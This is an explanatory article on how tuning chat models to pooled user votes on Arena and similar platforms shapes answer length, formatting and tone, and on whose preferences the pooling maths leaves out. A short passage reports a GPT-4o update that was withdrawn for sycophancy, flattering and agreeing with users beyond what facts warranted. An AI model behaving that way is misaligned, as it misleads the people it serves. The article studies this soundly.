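# How tuning chat models to pooled user votes shapes their style, and whose preferences lose

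## How pairwise votes become one score and a training target

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Training on text alone produces a model that continues documents. To get one that answers people in a way they like, developers collect human judgments of competing answers and train the model towards the answers that won, a step known as preference tuning. Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, uses the same kind of judgment to rank finished models. Visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote, and the site turns the votes into a public ranking.

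Both uses combine many people's votes into one number. Critics suspect that a model tuned to such a number drifts towards whatever wins quick votes, such as length, headings and bold text, praise for the user, and emoji. They also suspect that models tuned this way become more alike, and that people with minority tastes or expert knowledge get answers suited to other people. How plausible this is depends a good deal on how the votes are processed and used to tune the model.

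### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A visitor types a prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". According to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the visitor may continue the conversation with both models before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. *LMArena* (Zhang, 2025), a company profile from the research arm of the investor Contrary, adds that the ranking excludes votes cast after the names are visible. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) still describes the same blind procedure.

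Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, and because visitors bring their own questions, developers have no fixed set to prepare for. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024), which introduced the platform's method, presents these fresh prompts as a reflection of how people really use chat models. But voters don't give reasons, so a vote for A may mean that B got the arithmetic wrong or that A had a nicer table. Arena tries to separate content from style afterward with style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length and bold text.

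### From votes to a score

Chiang and colleagues turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor one score and predicts every contest from the difference between two scores. If model A has score sA and model B has score sB, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score would change none of them. A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable, usually counting a vote without a winner as half a win for each model. Some pairs of models meet far more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weight each battle by the inverse of the chance that its pair came up.

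Arena then multiplies the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to put them on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess. On that scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If A wins 58% of its battles against B, the odds are 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38. The natural logarithm of 1.38 is 0.32, and multiplying that by 174 gives A a lead of about 56 points. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, so a large minority of votes can go against a model whose lead looks decisive on a leaderboard.

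Chess ratings change after every game, whereas Arena fits its scores to all the votes at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains why: a running score never settles on the true value, while a score fitted to all the votes does, provided that a true value exists. Different groups of voters can produce the same score. A 58% win rate could come from a hundred people who each lean slightly towards A, or from 58 who always want A's manner and 42 who never do.

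Because the scores are estimates, Arena reports a margin of error with each. Since November 2025 it has also reported a rank spread, which runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. Arena defines the best as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own, and the worst as one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of the model's own. If five models are clearly ahead of a model and three more overlap with it, its rank spread is sixth to ninth.

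The scores also don't measure whether the answers were any good, however many votes come in. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. In the fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet across their whole sample, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to please, including the same voters over time, but this barely affected the ranking. That is reassuring for anyone who wants a stable order of models, but it also means that a model can climb the ranking while its users grow less satisfied with it.

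### From a score to a tuned model

Arena's scores belong to whole models. To train a chat model, a developer needs a score for each answer, including answers that nobody has voted on yet. A reward model supplies it. This is usually a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The training data are comparisons, each with a prompt, a winning answer and a losing one, and the formula is Bradley-Terry again, with answers in the place of models:

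P(y1 beats y2, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))))

For each comparison, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual winner. The penalty is 0.69 if the two answers have equal rewards, 0.13 if the winner's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty, and the model can use any feature that helps predict winners. If longer answers win somewhat more often over thousands of prompts, the model learns to reward length, whether voters liked the length itself or the fuller content that tended to come with it.

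The reward model's input is the prompt and the answer, usually with nothing about who is asking. A paediatrician and a frightened parent may type the same question about a child's fever and want quite different replies, but each candidate reply gets one reward. A reward model can pick up clues about the author from a prompt that opens with "I'm a nurse", for example, but most prompts reveal less. The reward model therefore fits the pooled preference, the single preference that comes from treating all the votes as if one person had cast them. That imaginary person is the aggregate voter, whose tastes may not match any real person's.

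The most established way to use the reward is reinforcement learning. The chat model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this would push the chat model towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. If training reached its target exactly, the result would be

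new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Take the 58% preference again, and suppose that the starting model produced the two answers equally often. The reward gap is 0.32. With β = 1, the tuned model would give the favoured answer 58% of the time, which matches the voters. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the gap in the exponent is ten times as large, the odds become about 25 to 1, and the tuned model gives the favoured answer 96% of the time. A mild lean among voters has become a fixed habit of the model. Real training stops short of the exact target, so the 96% is an illustration and not a forecast, but the direction holds whenever β is below 1.

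Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. They solved the relation above for the reward, which equals β times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer can train the chat model directly on the comparisons by raising the probability of the winner relative to the loser. This takes less compute and is simpler to run. It has the same training target as reinforcement learning with a reward model, so the arithmetic of the 58% example still applies, and the method still lacks information about who is asking.

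### Three routes from votes to style

The obvious route is to train on vote data. The developer applies one of the methods just described to comparisons that include the prompts and answers. These comparisons may come from paid raters, public collections or Arena itself. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company passes some of its visitors' feedback to model developers. The big public log that Chen and colleagues used contains about 1.8 million battles but no prompts or answers, so nobody could train a reward model of this kind on it alone.

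In June 2025 LMArena, as Arena was then called, said it was good when its data and pre-release tests help models optimize for people's preferences. In its January 2026 funding announcement, LMArena (2026) went further, stating that OpenAI, Google and xAI all use its evaluations to improve their models for user preferences, among other things. Neither statement shows how many votes developers train on, because a developer can use Arena's help to improve a model without training on any votes.

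Arena scores become a training target through selection. A developer builds several versions of a model, enters them on Arena under codenames and releases the one that scores best. Arena tells its users that AI companies test many variations to find the best one, and that users' feedback can influence which models move forward. Zhang describes labs picking from dozens of internal options. By April 2025, Arena had counted more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models. For example, the image model that users knew as "Nano-Banana" was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The Llama 4 variant that Meta tuned for Arena in April 2025 brought this kind of testing much less favorable attention.

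Choosing the highest-scoring version of a model can shift style even without training on votes. If ten versions have equally good content, and differences in style alone spread their scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best will on average score about 23 points above the group's mean. That is enough for a 53% win rate against a typical version. The step is small, but a developer can repeat it at every release and start each round from the previous winner.

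The remaining route does not need Arena. Companies with a popular chat product can collect approval signals from their own users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and turn them into a reward. Unlike voters in a battle, these users know which product wrote the answer and rate it on its own. Their verdict is absolute, like a vote of "both are bad". Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. They did not study thumbs ratings, but if those drift in the same way, a thumbs-down from 2023 does not mean the same thing as one from 2024. Approval signals also played a part in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for sycophancy, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users more than the facts or their interests warranted.

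A developer can therefore arrive at a style that Arena voters reward without using any Arena votes. A model's use of that style is thus weak evidence about how the model acquired it.

### Who votes, and what Arena has become

Very little is known about the voters. Each entry in the public log identifies its voter only by a code derived from a network address, so people who share an office connection can look like one voter, and a traveller can look like several. The log has fields for the language of the prompt, its difficulty and the length of the answers, but none for the voter's age, country, education or occupation. Zhang lists researchers, students, software developers and machine-learning engineers among the users, but gives no proportions. In January 2026, Arena claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, which shows wide reach but doesn't establish that the mix of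 users is balanced.

Voters are also a self-selected subset of visitors. In June 2026, Arena's *$100M in eight months* reported more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of the conversations without a vote presumably never called for one, since visitors can also chat with a model of their choice. The basic fit also counts every vote equally, so someone who votes five hundred times has five hundred times the influence of someone who votes once, and the aggregate leans towards the preferences of enthusiasts.

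The site began in April 2023 as a project of doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, under a research collective called LMSYS. It moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It became a company in the spring of 2025, started selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that September, and shortened its name from LMArena to Arena on 28 January 2026. Its vote count rose from about 3 million in April 2025 to 82 million by June 2026, but by then the site also ranked models for images, video, web development and documents, so the number of votes on plain text answers is probably a good deal lower.

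HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), dated 9 October, reports that the round, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Arena says its revenue is now running at more than $100 million a year. Its customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks.

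## The mathematics of pooling preferences that differ

A reward model fits a 58% win rate the same way whether it comes from users who all lean mildly toward one response or from two camps with opposed preferences. Only the second case has clear losers, the users in the camp that prefers the other response.

### Two camps and one reward

Let many users send the same prompt and compare the same two answers. Both contain the same facts, but one is long, with headings and bold text, and the other is short and plain. Of these users, 60% pick the long answer 90% of the time, and the remaining 40% pick it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is

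0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

which puts the long answer 56 points ahead on Arena's scale. No user has a preference like that. Voting alone, the larger group would put the long answer 382 points ahead, and the smaller group would put it 382 points behind.

As before, a 58% win rate means a reward gap of 0.32. The penalty that keeps the tuned model near its starting point, which researchers call the reference model, is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Write q for the reference model's probability of giving the long answer, p for the tuned model's, and Δ for the reward gap. Training maximizes

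p × Δ − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to p is zero, which gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + Δ/β

So tuning multiplies the reference odds by exp(Δ/β), which is the earlier formula for the tuned model applied to two answers. If the reference model writes both answers equally often, the long answer's share is again 58% at β = 1 and about 96% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the 40% of users in this population who like plain answers get one about 4% of the time.

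The average user does better with the 96% model than with the 58% model, even though the 58% model may seem fairer. About 52% of the 58% model's answers match the taste of the person who reads them, compared with about 59% for the 96% model and 60% for a model that always gives the long answer. If everybody must get the same mix of answers, the 96% model raises the average by giving fewer plain answers to the people who want them.

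The 58% model in effect picks one vote at random and applies it. Voting theorists call this kind of rule random dictatorship. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that gives nobody a reason to misstate their preferences. The rule's drawback is that people on both sides often get the style they dislike.

Developers can also amplify the majority's preference before reward training begins. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent projects collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority verdict. If five raters drawn at random from this population judge the pair, the long answer wins the majority about 65% of the time, compared with 58% for a single rater. With β = 0.1, that raises the tuned model's share of long answers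 from 96% to 99.8%.

### When the minority wins

None of this makes pooling a form of majority rule. Change the population so that 70% of users prefer the long answer weakly, picking it 60% of the time, while 30% reject it strongly and pick it only 5% of the time. Now the pooled rate is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435

The long answer loses by about 45 points, although seven users in ten prefer it. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β = 0.1, the tuned model gives the long answer in about 7% of its replies.

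The minority wins because a user's effect on the pooled rate depends on how far that user's own rate is from 50%. Each majority member's rate is 10 percentage points above 50%, and each minority member's is 45 below. Weighted by group size, the majority raises the pooled rate by 7 points and the minority lowers it by 13.5. In the earlier example, the two groups' rates were equally far from 50%, so the larger group won.

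That result depends on the mild majority voting inconsistently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assume simpler voters who always pick the answer that is better for them, however small the difference. If the 70% voted like that, the long answer would win at least 70% of its comparisons. Pooling is majority rule when there are two answers and everyone votes this way.

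Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students in the United States apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on user feedback therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a minor annoyance but leaves poorer ones without information they rely on to see how they could afford college.

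Whether a minority with a strong preference gets its way therefore depends partly on how consistently everyone else votes on a weak one. The minority can win if people who hardly care split their votes almost evenly, but not if a slight liking for bold text is enough to decide every vote. Voters can also gain influence by exaggerating their preferences. In the 70/30 population, the majority would only need to vote for its preferred style 70% of the time instead of 60% to bring the pooled rate to 50.5% and win.

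### Borda count and the mix of rivals

A chat model can answer a prompt in many ways, and with three or more candidate answers, the result also depends on which alternatives each answer is compared with. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the voter's identity, the instructions a rater followed, or noise in people's judgment. They prove that reward learning combines votes across hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule.

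An answer's Borda count here is its average probability of beating another candidate answer. By the theorem, an answer with a higher Borda count than another also gets a higher reward. This assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that also covers candidates that turn up unequally often. When the Bradley-Terry fit has minimized its training penalty, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

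Borda count of y = average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so sorting answers by reward gives the same order as sorting them by Borda count. The equation goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and later authors rediscovered it more than once.

The rivals' effect shows up when the 60/40 population also votes on a third answer, which is plain and contains a mistake. Every voter picks the correct plain answer over the flawed one 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1. If each person votes by their own Bradley-Terry model, their odds of picking the long answer over the flawed one are three times their odds of picking it over the correct plain one. People who like the long style therefore pick it over the flawed answer at 27 to 1, and people who dislike it do so at 1 to 3. In the pooled votes, the long answer beats the flawed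 one 68% of the time and the correct plain one 58% of the time.

The Borda counts below let an answer meet a copy of itself and score that as half a win.

| Mix of candidate answers | Long | Plain, correct | Plain, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of each | 58.6% | 55.7% | 35.7% |
| 10% long, 10% plain, 80% flawed | 65.1% | 69.2% | 45.7% |

When the three are equally common, the long answer gets the highest reward. When flawed answers dominate, the correct plain answer does, even though users' preferences are the same in both rows. All users prefer the plain answer to the flawed one, but they disagree about the long one, so having more flawed answers in the comparisons favours the plain answer.

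Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the rule to reward an answer that most people find acceptable over one with strong supporters and strong opponents. Critics of Borda count have long complained that it favours the bland. A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. They numbered the options from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone, and each option above that was worth double its number to half the population and nothing to the rest. Option 0.9 was therefore worth 0.9 on average but had a Borda count of only 50%, while option 0.7 was worth 0.7 on average and had a Borda count of 80%. The scores from ordinary reward learning closely followed Borda count rather than average value.

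The 80% of the data taken up by the flawed answer can consist of many versions of it. Candidates usually come from a language model, which may give the same answer in dozens of wordings and lengths. Halpern and colleagues call these near-duplicates approximate clones and warn that their number can change the rewards of other answers. A developer's sampling settings can thus affect which style wins, even if voters' preferences stay the same.

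Arena has a version of the same problem, because a model's score depends on the other models it is compared with. The site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. The weighting that Chiang and colleagues described should largely correct for that by fitting scores as if every pair were equally likely, but it can't correct for which models are on the list. If developers enter twenty variants with the same heavy formatting, every other model's average will depend more on how it does against heavy formatting.

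A developer who wanted the majority's favourite instead of the Borda winner might not find one, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and others that, under general preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. It also cites Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), who reweight the Bradley-Terry training penalty so that the learned ranking respects pairwise majorities in a simplified model of voters. Borda count therefore results from how developers usually fit the votes, and they could fit them differently.

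### Preference collapse

The 60/40 example began with a reference model that wrote both styles equally often. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the reference model favors one style. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chat model against a reward model. The paper assumes ideal conditions, in which the reward model captures human preferences perfectly, the chat model can represent any set of probabilities, and training reaches its target exactly.

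Even then, the tuned model reproduces the voters' preferences in general only if β is 1 and the reference model gives every answer equal probability. Suppose β is 1 and 58% of votes favour the long answer. If the reference model gives the long answer 90% of the time, the tuned odds are 9 × 1.38, so the tuned model gives it 93% of the time. If the reference model gives the plain answer 99% of the time, the tuned model gives the long answer only 1.4% of the time. If an answer has zero probability in the reference model, no finite reward can make the tuned model produce it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme preference collapse.

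A minority's answers can disappear because a small β magnifies the voters' lean or because a lopsided reference model passes on its own lean. Adjusting β can't fix both problems. For the reference model that gives the plain answer 99% of the time, a β of about 0.066 would happen to restore the long answer to 58%. On a prompt where the reference model gives both answers equally often, the same β would push the long answer to 99%.

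Xiao and colleagues tested for this imbalance in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared the answers' probabilities under the reference model. Very often one answer had nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same two answers were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is the cause. A text's probability is the product of one factor per token (a word or piece of a word), so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

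This is weaker evidence about style than it may seem, because each of those probabilities belongs to one exact string of words, and a style covers an enormous number of strings. A model can give almost no probability to any particular long answer and still write long answers most of the time. To show that a style had collapsed, one could add up the probabilities of all the answers in that style, or sample many answers and count how many are in it.

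The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, which makes the target proportional to exp(r(x, y)) and no longer dependent on the reference model. Applying this term directly made OPT-1.3B write text that didn't read like natural language. Applying it only to answers with a high enough reference probability worked better. The measured gap between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

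As a side effect, the average answer on Llama-2-7B grew from 108 tokens to 254. The method also aims to match the reward model's preferences, which are still pooled. Even if it worked perfectly in the 60/40 population, every user would get the long answer 58% of the time, including those who almost never want it.

### Distortion

Xiao and colleagues ask whether the tuned model matches the votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether it serves users well on average. They define an alignment method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, while a distortion of 2 means users could be getting half of it.

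In the paper's model, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and votes according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, which multiplies the difference in value between two answers by a number s. The larger s is, the more reliably users pick the answer they value more. (The paper uses β for this number, but β above is the weight of the KL penalty.) The analysis considers one prompt at a time and assumes unlimited comparisons.

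The trouble comes from the Bradley-Terry curve, which is steep near 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. If s is 4.6, a user picks something worthless over something ideal 1% of the time. Suppose 18% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 82% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. Users in the minority care ten times as much about the choice, but they pick A 99% of the time, only 49 points above an even split, while users in the majority pick B 61% of the time, 11 points above it. A therefore loses with 49.6% of the votes, even though its average utility is 0.18, more than twice B's 0.082.

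By pushing this construction to its limit, Gölz and colleagues show that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

K = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about 2.34 for s = 4.6. The missing information is about intensity, so collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a related limit: no procedure that learns only from such comparisons can always rank answers by average utility. They also found a reassuring case. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, the learned order generally matches the order by average utility. A style that splits users into camps breaks that condition.

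Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in pairwise votes, instead of using a single reward. In their analysis, direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF.

| Setting | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on moving away from the reference model | At most K², about 5.5 for s = 4.6 | K, about 2.34 |
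| Limited movement from the reference model | Can grow exponentially with s | K |
| The two answers in a pair are not drawn independently | No bound | K |

The alarming exponential result depends on a special setup. One of three answers, C, is very common in the comparison data but very rare in the reference model's output. The rewards of the other two, A and B, therefore reflect mainly how each does against C. The tuned model can barely produce C, so it has to choose between A and B, and it picks the one that a tiny minority loves over the one with much higher average utility. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad RLHF can get when the comparison data come from the reference model itself.

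*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, takes up that mismatch. It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, meaning that developers cap how extreme a reward can be. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both this paper and the original distortion paper. The analysis centres on how the distribution that supplies the training data differs from the model's outputs before RLHF. The exponential bound is best read as a warning about training on comparisons of answers unlike the ones the model writes. Developers who reuse old vote logs, full of answers from other companies' models, are closer to that situation than those who collect fresh comparisons of their own model's output.

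Low distortion wouldn't protect the 40% who like plain answers. In that population, with no limit on how far tuning can move the model, Nash learning would give the long answer every time, because it beats the plain one in 58% of votes. Average utility would be as high as a single policy can make it, but the minority would never get the plain answers it prefers. Gölz and colleagues say that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient, and they leave fairness as an open question.

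### Different tasks and different users

All these examples fix the prompt and let the users differ, but the same result can arise if everyone has the same taste and the prompts differ. Say the user wants a detailed guide in 60% of battles, and everyone picks the long answer 90% of the time. In the other 40%, the user has a quick question, and everyone picks the long answer 10% of the time. The pooled rate is again 58%, and the lead is again 56 points.

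Training on these votes harms nobody, because a reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn a reward gap between long and short replies of +2.2 for guides and −2.2 for quick questions. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces both lengths equally often, the tuned model almost always writes long guides and gives short replies to quick questions. This sharpening deprived the minority of plain answers when users differed, but here it gives people what they want more often.

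Even selection by arena score can favor a model that adapts its length to the task. Such a model would tie with an always-long version on guides and beat it 90% of the time on quick questions, for an overall win rate of 66% and a lead of 115 points. A developer who entered both would release the adaptive one. A model can't adapt this way when the users differ but the prompts are the same, because the input doesn't show which camp the user is in.

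Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give the simplest example of the loss from pooling in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Two equally common types of user prefer opposite answers, and each type values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy given each user's type can reach 1. They also show that information about users helps only if it is related to their preferences, and that otherwise the worst case is as bad as it is without the information.

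In practice, the line between tasks and users is blurry, because some prompts hold clues about who wrote them and some products add saved instructions and memories of earlier chats. Partial clues help some people at the expense of others. Suppose 70% of the people who write terse, lower-case prompts belong to the camp that likes plain answers. Among those prompts, the pooled rate for the long answer is 34%, and with β = 0.1 the tuned model almost never gives it. Most terse writers are now better off, but the 30% who wanted a long answer are now the outvoted minority.

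Even when a prompt makes the task clear, training may not teach the model to use that information. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model must generalize from a sparse sample of comparisons to new answers, new prompts and new people. A bonus for length learned from other prompts may carry over to questions where nobody wants it. Differences among users set a limit that better training on prompts alone can't remove. But today's models may not have reached that limit, and some of the unwanted length in their answers may come from ordinary errors of generalization.

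### Telling mild leaners from camps

How much a minority loses depends on how much people who send the same prompt disagree, and how consistently each of them votes. Pooled rates don't measure either, but repeated votes by the same users would. If every user picks the long answer 58% of the time, two votes by the same person on similar pairs agree about 51% of the time, compared with 82% in the population with two camps.

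That test needs several votes linked to each person. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that separate pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Linked votes from one user provide some of the same information as a ranking. Arena's public log has voter codes and answer lengths, so a rough version of the test for length alone looks feasible, though shared network addresses and differences between prompts would make the results less clear.

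A reward model can also learn to detect the effects of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of one score. They used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and left out the labels showing which was which. In one version of the method, the content of the conversation explained 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and 53% when the two were mixed. The researchers knew in advance that this dataset mixed two standards, but the size of the split in disagreements about style is still unknown.

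Developers have the other missing information: β, how close training comes to its target, how often the reference model writes in each style, and which answers went into the comparisons.

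## Which features of style win votes

The long answer's 58% win rate in the two-camp example was an assumption. Researchers estimate how much length, bold text or a cheerful tone adds to an answer's chances of winning by including measurements of style in the Bradley-Terry model. Arena calls this adjustment style control.

### How style control works

Style control keeps the gap between two scores and adds one term for each measured difference between the two answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, which introduced the method in August 2024, used four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The prediction becomes

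P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4)))

Each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ is that feature's weight. The fit now estimates the weights along with the scores.

To get z, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. A 520-token answer against a 500-token one gets 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while a 40-token answer against a 20-token one gets 20/60, or about 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader would notice only the one between the short answers. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that one unit equals one standard deviation across battles, which lets the weights be compared.

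The method can separate a model's strength from its wordiness only because answer lengths vary from battle to battle. Model A may usually write more than model B, but in some battles it writes less. If A does worse in those battles than its overall record would predict, the method gives length a positive weight. Models that usually write long answers then lose the part of their scores attributed to length.

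A score adjusted for length and formatting predicts the results of battles between answers that match on both. If length has a weight of 0.249, as it did in 2024, and a model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals', the adjustment removes about 43 points from the model's raw lead. The adjusted score still reflects tone, vocabulary and every other unmeasured habit, as well as substance. The adjustment also removes any real merit that tends to come with length.

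### Length, formatting and tone on Arena

In the 2024 results, length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally rated models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more list items would win about 51% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight of lists rose to 0.111 and that of bold to 0.056. Long answers tend to contain more of both, so these weights included part of the advantage associated with length.

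After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose high rank had puzzled many users, fell from sixth to eleventh, and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to eighteenth. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had shared sixth place with them, rose to fourth overall and from second to a tie for first on difficult prompts. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest ranked first with or without the adjustment, so its top rank didn't depend on the measured features.

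These models are long out of date, but Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, *RSI Arena*, 2026). A developer who wants to climb the default ranking now gains little from extra length or bold text, as long as voters reward them at the rate the regression estimates, but can still gain from habits it doesn't measure.

In 2025, Arena tested whether tone was one of those habits. It counted emoji and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Arena told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, encouraging or cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm, factual and straightforward.

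Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena suspects this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where users ask for abuse and vote against a chatbot that politely avoids it. If so, the preferred tone depends on the request, at least for very negative answers.

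These win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers. Arena had noticed that recent models were more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. If they were also better, cheerful answers would win more often even with voters who ignored tone. The regression, which does account for the model, also showed a strong advantage for positive tone. When tone and emoji were added to the adjustment, Grok 3 and the Llama 4 variant that Meta tuned for Arena fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

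Neither result measures flattery, because Arena's labels describe tone. Arena would label an answer positive if it cheerfully told a user that a business plan won't work, and neutral if it sycophantically endorsed a terrible plan in a calm, factual tone.

### What 137,000 French votes add

The most detailed current evidence comes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models from the arena's July 2026 data release. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, and the other two authors are at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL. The study leaves out ties and measures each answer as it stood when the user voted, because in 11% of cases the conversation continued afterwards.

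The researchers added features in stages. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
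| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

Every estimate accounts for which models were competing. The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. The estimates for bold, headers and lists shrink at each stage because these features tend to appear together, and by the last column the estimate for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading any of these figures as the effect of one feature alone.

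Most of the effects are small. An 11% rise in the odds takes an even contest to 52.6%, and a 3.3% rise takes it to 50.8%. But if the estimates simply combine, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text, headers, emoji and length than its rival would win about 57% of the time. Tuning can also amplify small preferences. If the starting model writes both versions of an answer equally often, tuning at β = 0.1 on a 52.6% preference for bold text would make it write the preferred version 74% of the time. For a 50.8% preference for emoji, the figure would be 58%.

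Vocabulary variety has the largest figure in the last column. The measure is the proportion of different words in each stretch of 50, averaged over the answer, so length alone doesn't lower the score. The estimate stayed between 11.7% and 13.3% when the researchers changed the measure, left out common function words or removed capitalized words. They avoid calling the feature richness of vocabulary because technical and subject-specific words also raise the score, so an answer that uses the right medical terms may win for its content rather than its varied vocabulary.

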